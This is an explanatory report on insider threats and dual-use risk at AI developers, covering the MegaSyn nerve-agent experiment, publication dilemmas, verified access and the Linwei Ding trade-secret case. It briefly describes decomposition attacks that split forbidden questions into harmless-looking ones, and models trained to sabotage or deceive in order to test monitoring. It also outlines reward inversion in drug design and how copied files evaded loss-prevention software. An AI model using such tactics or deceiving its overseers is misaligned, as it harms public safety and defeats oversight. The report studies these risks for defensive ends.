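# Insider threats and dual use in AI development: why developers' intentions are hard to verify

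## Insiders, dual use and intent: the basic ideas

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets will use that access to cause harm. Security services and companies have long worried about spying, fraud and sabotage by insiders. They now also worry about insiders at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, because these companies hold assets that rivals and foreign states want, and many employees handle those assets every day. Much AI research is also dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends, so someone who watches a researcher at work often cannot tell which end the researcher has in mind.

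In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy observed that there was a large literature on how to build safe machines but none on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent one. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues surveyed how attackers could exploit AI and urged researchers to take the dual-use nature of their own work seriously.

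### Who counts as an insider

In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence and security institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They describe trusting someone as giving that person access to things one values. An insider exploits that access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes.

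The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines "insider" more broadly. In its *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors and repair staff. An honest employee is therefore an insider under CISA's definition but not under Martin and Mercer's. The broader definition is more convenient for the cases below, because an employer who grants access does not yet know whether the recipient is honest or malicious. From here on, an insider is anyone with legitimate access, from intern to owner, and a malicious insider is one who fits Martin and Mercer's description.

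Insiders cause plenty of harm without malice. CISA distinguishes accidents (an employee mistypes an address and sends a confidential document to a competitor) from negligence (an employee who knows the policy lets a stranger follow them through a secure door), and both from intentional acts, which people commit for personal benefit or out of a grievance. According to the overview *Malicious Insider Threats*, better training or procedures may prevent honest mistakes, while better engagement of staff may deter negligence. Neither does much to stop a person who knows the rules and has decided to break them. Unless stated otherwise, the discussion here concerns such people. Some authors now apply the word "insider" to AI models that have access of their own, as in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), but the insiders in the following cases are people.

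### What insiders at an AI developer can reach

The most concentrated asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Staff also work with training code, training data, product and research plans, and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives a deployed model before any user writes to it.

Know-how is harder to protect than any of these. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas techniques exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. They can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. To show how valuable a technique may be, the researchers note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing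 power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

Employees also get to use models before the public does, and with fewer safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions too, which lack the safety filters of the public product. A malicious insider may therefore have a stronger and less restricted tool than any an outsider can buy.

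Four kinds of harm follow from this access.

- **Theft** is the copying of weights, code or trade secrets for the insider's own use or someone else's. The US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on such charges, as Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported.
- **Spying** is the covert collection of information for a competitor, a state or another outside party. It can go on for years, and the spy need not remove a single file.
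- **Tampering** is the secret alteration of a model, its training data or its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide it into sabotage, which makes the model perform worse, and subversion, which makes the model itself work for the attacker.
- **Unauthorised use** is the running of a company's models for ends that the company has not approved, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

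An outsider must break in before doing any of this, but an insider doesn't have to. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) makes this point about both poisoned training data and stolen weights.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, the most serious kind of theft, as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a competent thief leaves little evidence. The concern rests largely on thefts of other material and on what insiders could do with their access. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders.

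### Dual use in two senses

In its older sense, from arms control and export law, "dual use" describes items with both civil and military applications. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, gives this definition and extends it to software and technology. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the phrase back as far as a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, whose writers already treated the idea as familiar.

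The broader sense of dual use distinguishes beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever the user is. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) presents both senses and adopts the broader one, in which a technology has a primary purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend.

The broader sense of dual use fits some cases better than the civil and military sense. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Impact Ethics, 2026) gives the example of digital contact tracing, which served public health during the COVID-19 pandemic but also raised fears of lasting surveillance, with no military use involved. An example closer to AI development is Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit "zero-days", software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Defenders can use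 such a finding to repair the program, but attackers can use it to break in. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic therefore gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not put it on general sale. Such flaws can have civil and military uses, but criminals also use them to attack hospitals.

The law has not settled whether AI models count as dual-use. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, contrasted a US executive order that labelled general-purpose models "dual-use" because of their capabilities with the EU's AI Act, which did not apply the term to models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In any case, export rules govern where an item may go and barely address its developer's intentions.

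A dual-use dilemma arises when someone must decide whether to do or publish work whose benefits they cannot separate from its possible misuse. In *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2008) argue that scientists should consider how others could misuse well-intentioned research, and should sometimes avoid a project if it could cause great harm. By then, the debate had moved from materials and equipment to research itself. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* illustrates this shift with an influential 2004 US report on biotechnology and terrorism.

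Nearly all of these definitions assume that the wrongdoer is someone other than the researcher. The one that *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* presents as typical refers to "malevolent non researchers" who might steal dangerous agents or exploit a scientist's results. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* likewise contrasts researchers who mean no harm with the people who later repurpose their knowledge. The robotics definition even makes the developer's innocence part of the term's meaning. Insider threats break this assumption, because the researcher and the misuser are the same person. Asking researchers to reflect on how others might abuse their work does not help when the researcher is the person who needs to be restrained.

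### Person, act, product, institution

Intent is the purpose for which a person acts. It differs from the outcome and from motive, which is the reason behind the purpose, such as money, resentment, a cause or fear for one's family. An engineer who copies source code in the hope of getting a better job intends to copy it but may not wish anyone harm, yet CISA lists such people among malicious insiders. Pistillo and colleagues note that common definitions of insider risk even cover people who believe their actions are righteous. Here, harmful intent means intending to use one's access for an end that one knows is forbidden or dangerous to others.

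That definition needs its second half because two existing measures work well for an intern but badly for a chief executive or an owner. Martin and Mercer measure betrayal by whether a purpose is authorised, and a chief executive or an owner can authorise almost anything. CISA measures harm mainly by the damage to the organisation, but orders from the top may serve the company while endangering everyone else.

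Anyone who wants protection against harmful intent can examine four different things.

One is the person. Before hiring, employers screen a candidate's identity, employment history, criminal record, debts or foreign ties to judge whether the candidate would do harm. Of the four, only this one tries to assess intent directly.

Another kind of check concerns the act, meaning what somebody did and whether the rules allowed it. Logs record who opened which file, guards search bags, and software raises an alarm at an unusual download. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report to regulators every violation of security protocols by staff, even when nobody has established malicious intent.

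A company or an outside assessor can also test the finished model. The tester might look for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose. The tester does not need to know who put it there or why. Testing is useless against theft, because a stolen copy behaves exactly like the original.

Finally, there is the institution, meaning who must approve a step, who can see it, and who can stop whom. The simplest example is two-person control, a rule that at least two authorised people must approve a sensitive action. It doesn't require judging anyone's character, because one malicious employee cannot complete the action alone. It fails if both people are malicious, if the second approves without checking, or if somebody senior can suspend the rule. The question behind the OpenAI board dispute is whether trust in the people at the top can make up for that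 last weakness.

Security practitioners already combine several of these. Martin and Mercer, writing for RUSI, sort protective measures into those taken before someone is trusted (vetting), those taken afterwards (continuous monitoring) and foundations such as governance. These groups correspond roughly to the person, the act and the institution. Banerjee and Aarne add the product by treating tests of the model as one of four defences, alongside secure infrastructure, audits of training data and monitoring of the model in use.

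Experts do not seem to consider personnel vetting the most important way to improve AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society to rank what would most improve it. Personnel vetting is among the paper's priority areas but not among the ten rated most important, which include audits, tamper-resistant hardware for weights and sharing information about incidents. The ranking reflects opinions, and three of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells security assessments, a conflict the paper discloses. The ranking still suggests where people close to the problem expect results.

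### Why intent resists verification

Nobody can observe intent directly, so it has to be inferred from other evidence. In their framework, Delaney and colleagues ask developers to assess insiders by means, motive and opportunity. The evidence they list under motive consists of background-check procedures, security violations and counts of employees whom the company has flagged, all of which concern conduct or process. They accept that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk.

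Inferring intent through vetting is also less reliable than its routine use suggests. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as a field where many customs have little solid evidence behind them and practitioners struggle to identify valid warning signs. This is probably partly because the data are incomplete. The most skilled insiders may never be discovered, so any profile built on known cases describes only those who were caught. And since malicious employees are presumably rare, even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly innocent people.

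Intent can change after hiring, so even an accurate background check at hiring cannot rule out a later threat. CISA's account of malicious insiders includes many workplace events, such as being passed over for a promotion, not getting a bonus or being dismissed. The agency added material on involuntary departures when it revised its guide in 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Pressure can also come from criminals who recruit an employee or from a government that coerces one of its citizens abroad.

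People can also fake loyalty. Spies pose as loyal colleagues, sometimes for years, and can prepare for screening if they know what the screeners look for. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their vetting and monitoring to regulators in a confidential annex, because the details would help a malicious insider. But keeping those details confidential also makes the safeguards harder for outsiders to check.

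Courts regularly infer intent from concealment, lies and payments. But they do so after the event, usually because the act itself already looked wrong, and they can compel evidence in ways an employer cannot.

Dual use makes malicious insiders harder to identify in AI development because their actions may look entirely proper. Anthropic trains models to sabotage or deceive so that it can check whether its monitoring catches them. It has also used a version of Mythos Preview without safety filters in a trial that measured how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Both are safety work, but both require employees to build or operate something a malicious insider would want. Until someone deploys the sabotaging model or takes the protocol home, an honest tester and a dishonest one could leave the same log entries.

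## The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, and its staff had never considered the question. As an experiment, chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina used MegaSyn, the company's drug-design software, to look for molecules resembling VX, a nerve agent that can kill in a dose of a few milligrams.

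In less than six hours, MegaSyn proposed about 40,000 candidates. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the candidates included VX, other known chemical weapons and many apparently new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina and Ekins published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that organized the conference. They had not made any of the molecules, and they left out the details needed to repeat the work.

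### What the team changed

MegaSyn is a generative model that proposes new molecules much as a language model proposes new sentences. Another part of the system scores each molecule, and the generator shifts towards the kinds that score well. Normally the score rises if a molecule seems likely to act on a disease and falls if it seems likely to be poisonous. For the experiment, the team turned the penalty for toxicity into a reward.

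Everything else stayed much as it was. Urbina told Scientific American that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. The beneficial and harmful systems therefore used the same technology but rewarded different things. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the difference as little more than a change of sign.

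The dangerous ability is very hard to remove because a model can avoid poisons only if it can recognise them. A better toxicity predictor therefore helps people design safer drugs, but it also helps them find poisons.

The experiment also illustrates why intent is hard to verify. An inspector who had examined MegaSyn the day before would have found an ordinary drug-design tool. During the run, an inspector would have had to read the scoring rule to notice anything unusual. The rule would have revealed the software's target but not the reason for choosing it, because a poisoner would have used the same setting as Urbina and Ekins, who wanted to warn people.

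### What the researchers had overlooked

"We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade", the four authors wrote. Ekins reproduces the passage in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The team had been vaguely aware of security worries about pathogens and toxic chemicals but thought these did not concern people who worked on computers. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed them.

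Other speakers at the conference seem to have had similar experiences. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) that considering what harm their research could do led many participants to rethink it. They conclude that the intention behind a project is often less of a problem than its researchers' lack of awareness of dual use. That is plausible for the scientists they met, but malicious researchers are unlikely to be found among people who accept an invitation to discuss arms control. Raising awareness might even suggest harmful uses to a malicious researcher.

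Ekins and Urbina felt uneasy when they saw the results, and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this was right, because they had shown the threat and had no reason to go further. Ekins recounts that Spiez Laboratory reviewed the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut more details from a text the team had already censored. He has since spoken about the work to the White House and defence agencies and at many scientific meetings, and he still asks in his slides, "should it have even happened?"

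His recommendations include more ethics training, especially for computing students. The evidence for such training is weak. McNamara and colleagues (2018) asked two groups of technology professionals about a series of ethical problems, after showing one group the Association for Computing Machinery's ethics guidelines. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups' answers. Reading a code is a much weaker treatment than taking a course, so the result doesn't show that all training fails.

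### How far a molecule is from a weapon

Turning a proposed molecule into a weapon is difficult. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to put theoretical possibilities into practice. Someone would still have to make the substance, keep it stable and deliver it without dying. Brackmann and colleagues add that an attacker would find it easier to make traditional agents by known routes than to develop something new.

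The toxicity figures are also uncertain. They are untested model predictions, which tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike those the model was trained on, and many of the proposed molecules were. VX's appearance on the list showed that the search worked, but VX was already a known chemical weapon.

In the same article, Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, was more worried, because rapid generation of candidates could still speed up the work of someone who has the other skills. That seems right, but nobody has measured by how much. The objection refutes the headline claim that AI had put new nerve agents within anyone's reach. It doesn't affect the finding about the reversed reward, which doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule is toxic.

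Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology actually helps to produce weapons. 3D printing is a precedent for her caution. Brackmann and colleagues recall that arms-control experts once feared it would let people print weapons equipment and evade export controls, but so far it has not developed that way. On the present evidence, small precautions such as withholding the details of a method are easy to justify, but broad restrictions on drug-discovery software are harder to justify because they would certainly hinder medicine to prevent a harm of unknown probability.

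### The dual-use dilemma

Ethicists had analyzed this kind of problem in biology long before. Miller and Selgelid give the example of Australian scientists who wanted to control mouse plagues by making the mice infertile. In 2001, the scientists reported that the mousepox virus they had modified for this purpose killed even vaccinated mice. The research might have produced a useful form of pest control, but it also suggested that someone might make smallpox resistant to vaccination. This is a dilemma because something of moral value is lost whether or not the research is done.

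The choice can arise before any discovery is made. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* gives the example of physicists who were unsure whether to work on the atomic bomb at all.

Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are good in themselves. They set aside work whose ultimate purpose is to use or stockpile biological weapons, because they consider it simply wrong and therefore not a dilemma. The dilemma concerns research with an acceptable purpose that somebody else could misuse, so they distinguish the "original" users of the research from "secondary" users with other aims.

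This scheme depends on knowing the original researcher's purpose, which is sometimes in doubt. Defensive research is the hardest case, because scientists protecting people against a biological weapon need to understand how a pathogen causes disease, evades the immune system and spreads, and a weapons programme needs the same knowledge. International law has this difficulty too. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but, as Brackmann and colleagues point out, it has no system for verifying compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have one, and its inspectors have confirmed the destruction of more than 99% of declared stockpiles. But they would find it much harder to check a night's computation on an office machine than to count shells and barrels.

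Text generators pose a milder form of the dilemma. A model that drafts translations and job advertisements can also write fake news or thousands of invented product reviews. Even if "dual use" seems too grave a term for a fake review that endangers no one by itself, the case for using it is that the amount of harm matters more than the kind of material involved, and disinformation in bulk could damage elections.

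Good intent does not settle any of these cases, because other people can use the results. Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist writing for Impact Ethics, argues that others recombine and adapt knowledge in ways its producers cannot foresee, and that nobody oversees the whole process. He therefore wants to ask who could notice a risk at each stage and whether they have the means to act. He would have researchers, funders, institutions and governments share the responsibility, with stronger oversight for greater risks. He also warns against using "dual use" as an accusation, since researchers who feel accused stop talking about risks.

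His argument is convincing about well-meaning researchers, but shared responsibility can also help a malicious one to hide if each reviewer assumes that another has checked. People also do not always remain in the role of original user. Miller and Selgelid mention Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for the uranium-enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands and then largely established Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. He had worked inside the industry, so he did not need to come across someone else's published results.

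### Research rules in biology, and proposals for AI

Biologists have tried to manage the dilemma with a procedure. The 2004 US report on biotechnology and terrorism listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more contagious. Miller and Selgelid adopt the list and suggest additions, including any experiment with the smallpox virus. The list's advantage is that reviewers can ask what an experiment would produce without first judging the character of the person proposing it.

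US policy later adopted the term "dual use research of concern" for life-science work that someone could directly misapply with serious consequences. Under a 2012 federal policy, agencies reviewed the research they funded for such risks and required plans to reduce them. The rules work mainly through federal funding, so they would do little to constrain a frontier developer that pays for its own research.

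For AI, similar ideas have mostly remained proposals. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked which norms might apply from other dual-use fields, which had developed measures such as export controls and review before publication. Ekins calls for oversight of purely computational research that could produce models for designing toxins or biological agents, and for an assessment of benefits and risks before such work begins. US rules came closest to this with a May 2024 White House policy that encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens or toxins.

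That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it and halted federal funding for some dangerous experiments. The order now guides US rules more than the 2024 text does, and it covers biological experiments, not AI models. Anyone modelling AI rules on the American system would therefore be copying a system that the US government has decided to rewrite.

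Who should do the reviewing is also disputed. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) describes a conflict between freedom of research and the duty to avoid harm, and argues that self-governance by the profession does not adequately protect biosecurity. Self-governance has a further weakness in AI, because a committee can review only the projects researchers disclose, and AI projects can be easier to hide. A biologist hiding a project must still obtain materials and use a laboratory, whereas MegaSyn ran in one night and, according to Scientific American, on a 2015 Mac.

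### When publication helps attackers

If the work goes ahead, somebody must decide how much of it to publish. AI researchers argued about this in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and its critics borrowed their arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

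Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that lessons from computer security may not apply to AI. They propose weighing two effects of a publication against each other.

Publication affects security in two ways. First, it can help attackers. It helps them little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway, or if they cannot understand or apply it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. Second, it can help defenders. How much it helps them depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Publication improves security if it helps defenders more than attackers, and this comparison matters more when an attack could do more harm.

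Criminals have a fair chance of finding a flaw in a web browser on their own, so publishing it gives them only a modest advantage. The browser's maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. It therefore makes sense to tell the maker before telling the public.

Nearly every factor that favoured publishing the browser flaw counts against publishing a paper that explains how to produce a dangerous virus for which no vaccine exists. Few attackers could have made the discovery themselves, so the paper helps them much more than publishing the flaw did. Defenders learn of the danger, but knowing about a virus doesn't guarantee a vaccine, as HIV shows. Even if scientists found one, health services would have to deliver it to millions of people, some of whom would refuse it.

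Some harms fall in between. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Replacing the locks would have solved the problem completely, but many owners would not have wanted to pay for that.

MegaSyn is another mixed case. A detailed recipe would have had little defensive value, because nobody can patch the human body against nerve agents the way they can patch software. But the warning was valuable because the people who needed it had not thought of the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe stress that researchers can release an insight while keeping back code, data or a trained model. By that standard, the team's decision to publish the warning and withhold the method looks sound. Some risk remained, since the basic idea can be stated in a sentence.

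The model leaves out the other benefits of open science, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge. It also supplies no numbers, so a researcher who applies it has to guess how skilled potential attackers are. Finally, it assumes that the person applying it wants to prevent misuse. A malicious insider who wanted to release something dangerous could argue as fluently as anyone else that the release would help defenders, which is a reason to have someone other than the author decide.

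Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that openness would improve security less in AI than in computer security. Models that find software flaws now complicate that comparison even within computer security. Defenders can fix a published flaw with one patch, but releasing a model that finds flaws lets every user keep finding more, and defenders have to patch each one before an attacker exploits it.

### Access for verified users

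The main answer so far is to check people's identity and qualifications before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. Wybitul (2025) makes the most detailed case for this in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. He begins with questions whose danger depends on who is asking, such as which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants to make a virus harder to stop.

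A chatbot that sees only the text of a request has to guess the user's intentions. Refusing denies help to the vaccine researcher, but answering exposes the chatbot to what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones. The user can also invent a respectable reason for asking.

Under his proposal, the developer and outside experts first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk. For biology, he would build on laboratory safety levels and the policies on dual use research of concern, though experts would have to divide their broad categories much more finely. Each category then gets its own check. Basic knowledge stays open, a moderate-risk category might require proof of identity, and a high-risk one a biosafety certificate. As the model answers, a classifier identifies the answer's category and the system checks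 whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and explain how to get access, or, where the classification is uncertain, answer but keep a more detailed record.

The burden on ordinary users may be small. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than two dollars per user. Where a chatbot already refuses to answer, verification can only help honest users, because it gives them a way to get an answer. He concedes that verification records could expose people to surveillance, that researchers in some countries cannot obtain the certificates, and that some harmful knowledge may not fit neatly into categories. Nobody has yet tested the classifiers for this purpose.

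Cybersecurity has moved furthest towards such a system. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a scheme in which most users get a model that blocks requests to develop exploits, while authorised security researchers can make such requests, subject to identity checks and closer monitoring. Two releases in 2026 took a broadly similar approach. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity partners. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

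These restrictions keep a powerful tool from most criminals and give defenders time to repair flaws before others find them. Wybitul writes that the danger of an ambiguous request depends on who made it and for what purpose, but his checks establish only who made it. A passport shows who someone is, and a biosafety certificate shows that the holder has met certain requirements. Neither shows what the holder will do with the answer. Wybitul expects identity checks mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators, which is a more realistic aim than detecting bad intent.

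Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would probably have passed any such check, because it was a real drug company with experienced scientists and a legitimate need for toxicity models. An employee there who wanted the 40,000 molecules for another reason would probably have passed too. Limits on what users can do could still reduce the damage. Ekins told Scientific American that developers could offer drug-discovery models through an online interface that steers users away from toxic molecules and caps how many molecules they can generate at once. A cap works even if the developer can't tell honest users from dishonest ones.

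The developer's own staff are a harder problem, since verified access is designed for customers and staff have early access and "helpful-only" versions. The company can turn off some of Astra's filters for a legitimate purpose. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that government testers examined the model with its cyber filters disabled. Somebody at a developer must also be able to add names to the list of approved users, change what the classifier blocks, and read or delete the logs. A person who can do these things alone doesn't need a false identity or a clever prompt. If they can copy the model's weights, they may not even need to use it through the company's systems.

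## A theft at Google and a hidden recorder at OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a private account. Google found out only around the time he left. His case is one of the best-documented insider thefts at a large AI developer, because prosecutors presented their evidence to a jury and a judge then took nearly seven months to decide what it proved about his intentions.

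In October 2026, federal agents arrested another engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI, on a charge of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. In both cases, investigators gathered plenty of evidence about what happened but had much more trouble establishing why.

### How Ding took the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the company's hardware and software. In March 2024, the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced his indictment. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded trade secrets to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

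Around 13 June 2022, three weeks after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company, which Mint names as Rongshu, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. Ding went to China that October and stayed until late March 2023. He joined meetings where potential investors heard that he was the chief technology officer and owned 20% of the stock. By the end of May 2023, he was running his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

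On 24 November 2023, Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes the event as the "Demo Day" of MiraclePlus, an investment firm that runs a training camp for start-ups. One of Zhisuan's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google eventually heard about the presentation and locked Ding out of its network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* showed that he had downloaded the stolen files from the cloud account to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors also said he had lied to an investigator who asked whether he had Google documents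 on his personal computer.

Published accounts differ on how much he took, mostly because they count different things. The original indictment mentioned more than 500 files. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan* put the figure at more than 1,000 when prosecutors added charges in February 2025. After the trial, the department referred to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Those pages are probably a subset of everything he copied, which the government put at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

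The trade secrets Ding took fell into seven categories, covering Google's specialised AI chips, the network card that connects its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This was technology needed to build and run a system that could train large models, and none of the categories consisted of model weights. Prosecutors argued that the secrets would have let Ding skip much of the design work.

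### Why Google's monitoring missed it

Google used data-loss-prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving a company's network. According to the indictment, Ding avoided detection by copying the contents of internal files into new documents before uploading them. Such software has to recognise confidential material to stop it, so it works less well when an employee has changed the material's form. Ding had stopped the charged uploads months before the Beijing presentation gave him away, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is right only in a weak sense when it credits the company with detecting the theft.

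The building's entry records were misleading too. In December 2023, Ding let another person scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he would appear to be working in the United States. That person, whom prosecutors described as one of his former interns, may or may not have known the purpose. A badge reader only detects the card, and nobody seems to have compared its records with other evidence of where Ding was.

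Ding's job gave him access to confidential files, so opening one was not suspicious in itself. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled its confidential files inconsistently. This was a legal defence because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The jury rejected the defence, but such wide access is still a security problem, because an investigator can learn almost nothing from a record that someone opened a document 160,000 people were allowed to read.

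Narrower access might have reduced the theft without anyone judging Ding's character. It could not have protected the files he needed for his work, but it might have kept him away from some of the seven categories. Thousands of honest engineers would also have had to ask for documents they could previously open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' point about know-how applies here too, because an engineer who copied nothing could still have taken much of the design to a new employer in his head.

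A better background check in 2019 would probably not have prevented the theft. The Chinese job offer came three years after Google hired the engineer, and Bloomberg Government reports that he began looking for work in China in May 2022, the month of the first upload. Google could have learned about his outside jobs later, for instance by regularly asking staff about other employment and checking their answers. Concealing a directorship breaks a rule whatever the engineer's reasons, so Google would not have had to work out whether he was disloyal or just ambitious.

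### What prosecutors have to prove

Prosecutors first charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and later added economic espionage. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and cover the same kinds of act, such as copying, downloading or uploading a trade secret without permission, but prosecutors have to prove a different state of mind for each. Alfozan is instead accused of violating the federal wiretapping law, which protects private conversations whether or not they contain trade secrets.

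| Offence | What the defendant did | What the defendant intended or knew | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Took or copied a trade secret without permission | The act would benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or its agent | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | Took or copied a trade secret without permission | The secret would bring economic benefit to someone other than its owner, and the owner would suffer harm | 10 years |
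| Interception of oral communications | Used, or tried to use, a device to capture a private conversation | The device would capture the conversation | 5 years |

Ordinary theft also requires intent, which The Next Web leaves out when it describes the foreign state connection as the whole difference between espionage and theft. An engineer who copies a design by mistake, or takes it home to finish an urgent task, does not commit theft simply by having the file. Intent to benefit someone else is relatively easy to infer when the engineer is founding a competing company. Intent to benefit a government is harder to infer, because a founder can want customers, money and reputation without caring whether any state gains.

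Self-interest does not rule out economic espionage. In an earlier appeal, which Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* summarises, the defendant claimed that he had meant to benefit himself and not China. The court upheld the conviction because the evidence was enough for a jury to find that he intended to benefit China or organisations under its control. It also held that prosecutors did not need to prove that China had sponsored him. A thief can therefore commit economic espionage without instructions from a government, as long as he intends or knows that the theft will benefit that government.

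### The jury and the judge disagree

The prosecution argued that Ding intended to help China build computing infrastructure. In presentations to investors, he cited Chinese policies that promote AI. In late 2023, he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of several programmes that encourage experts to bring their skills to China. He promised in his application to help the country reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two state-controlled organisations on a supercomputer and custom chips.

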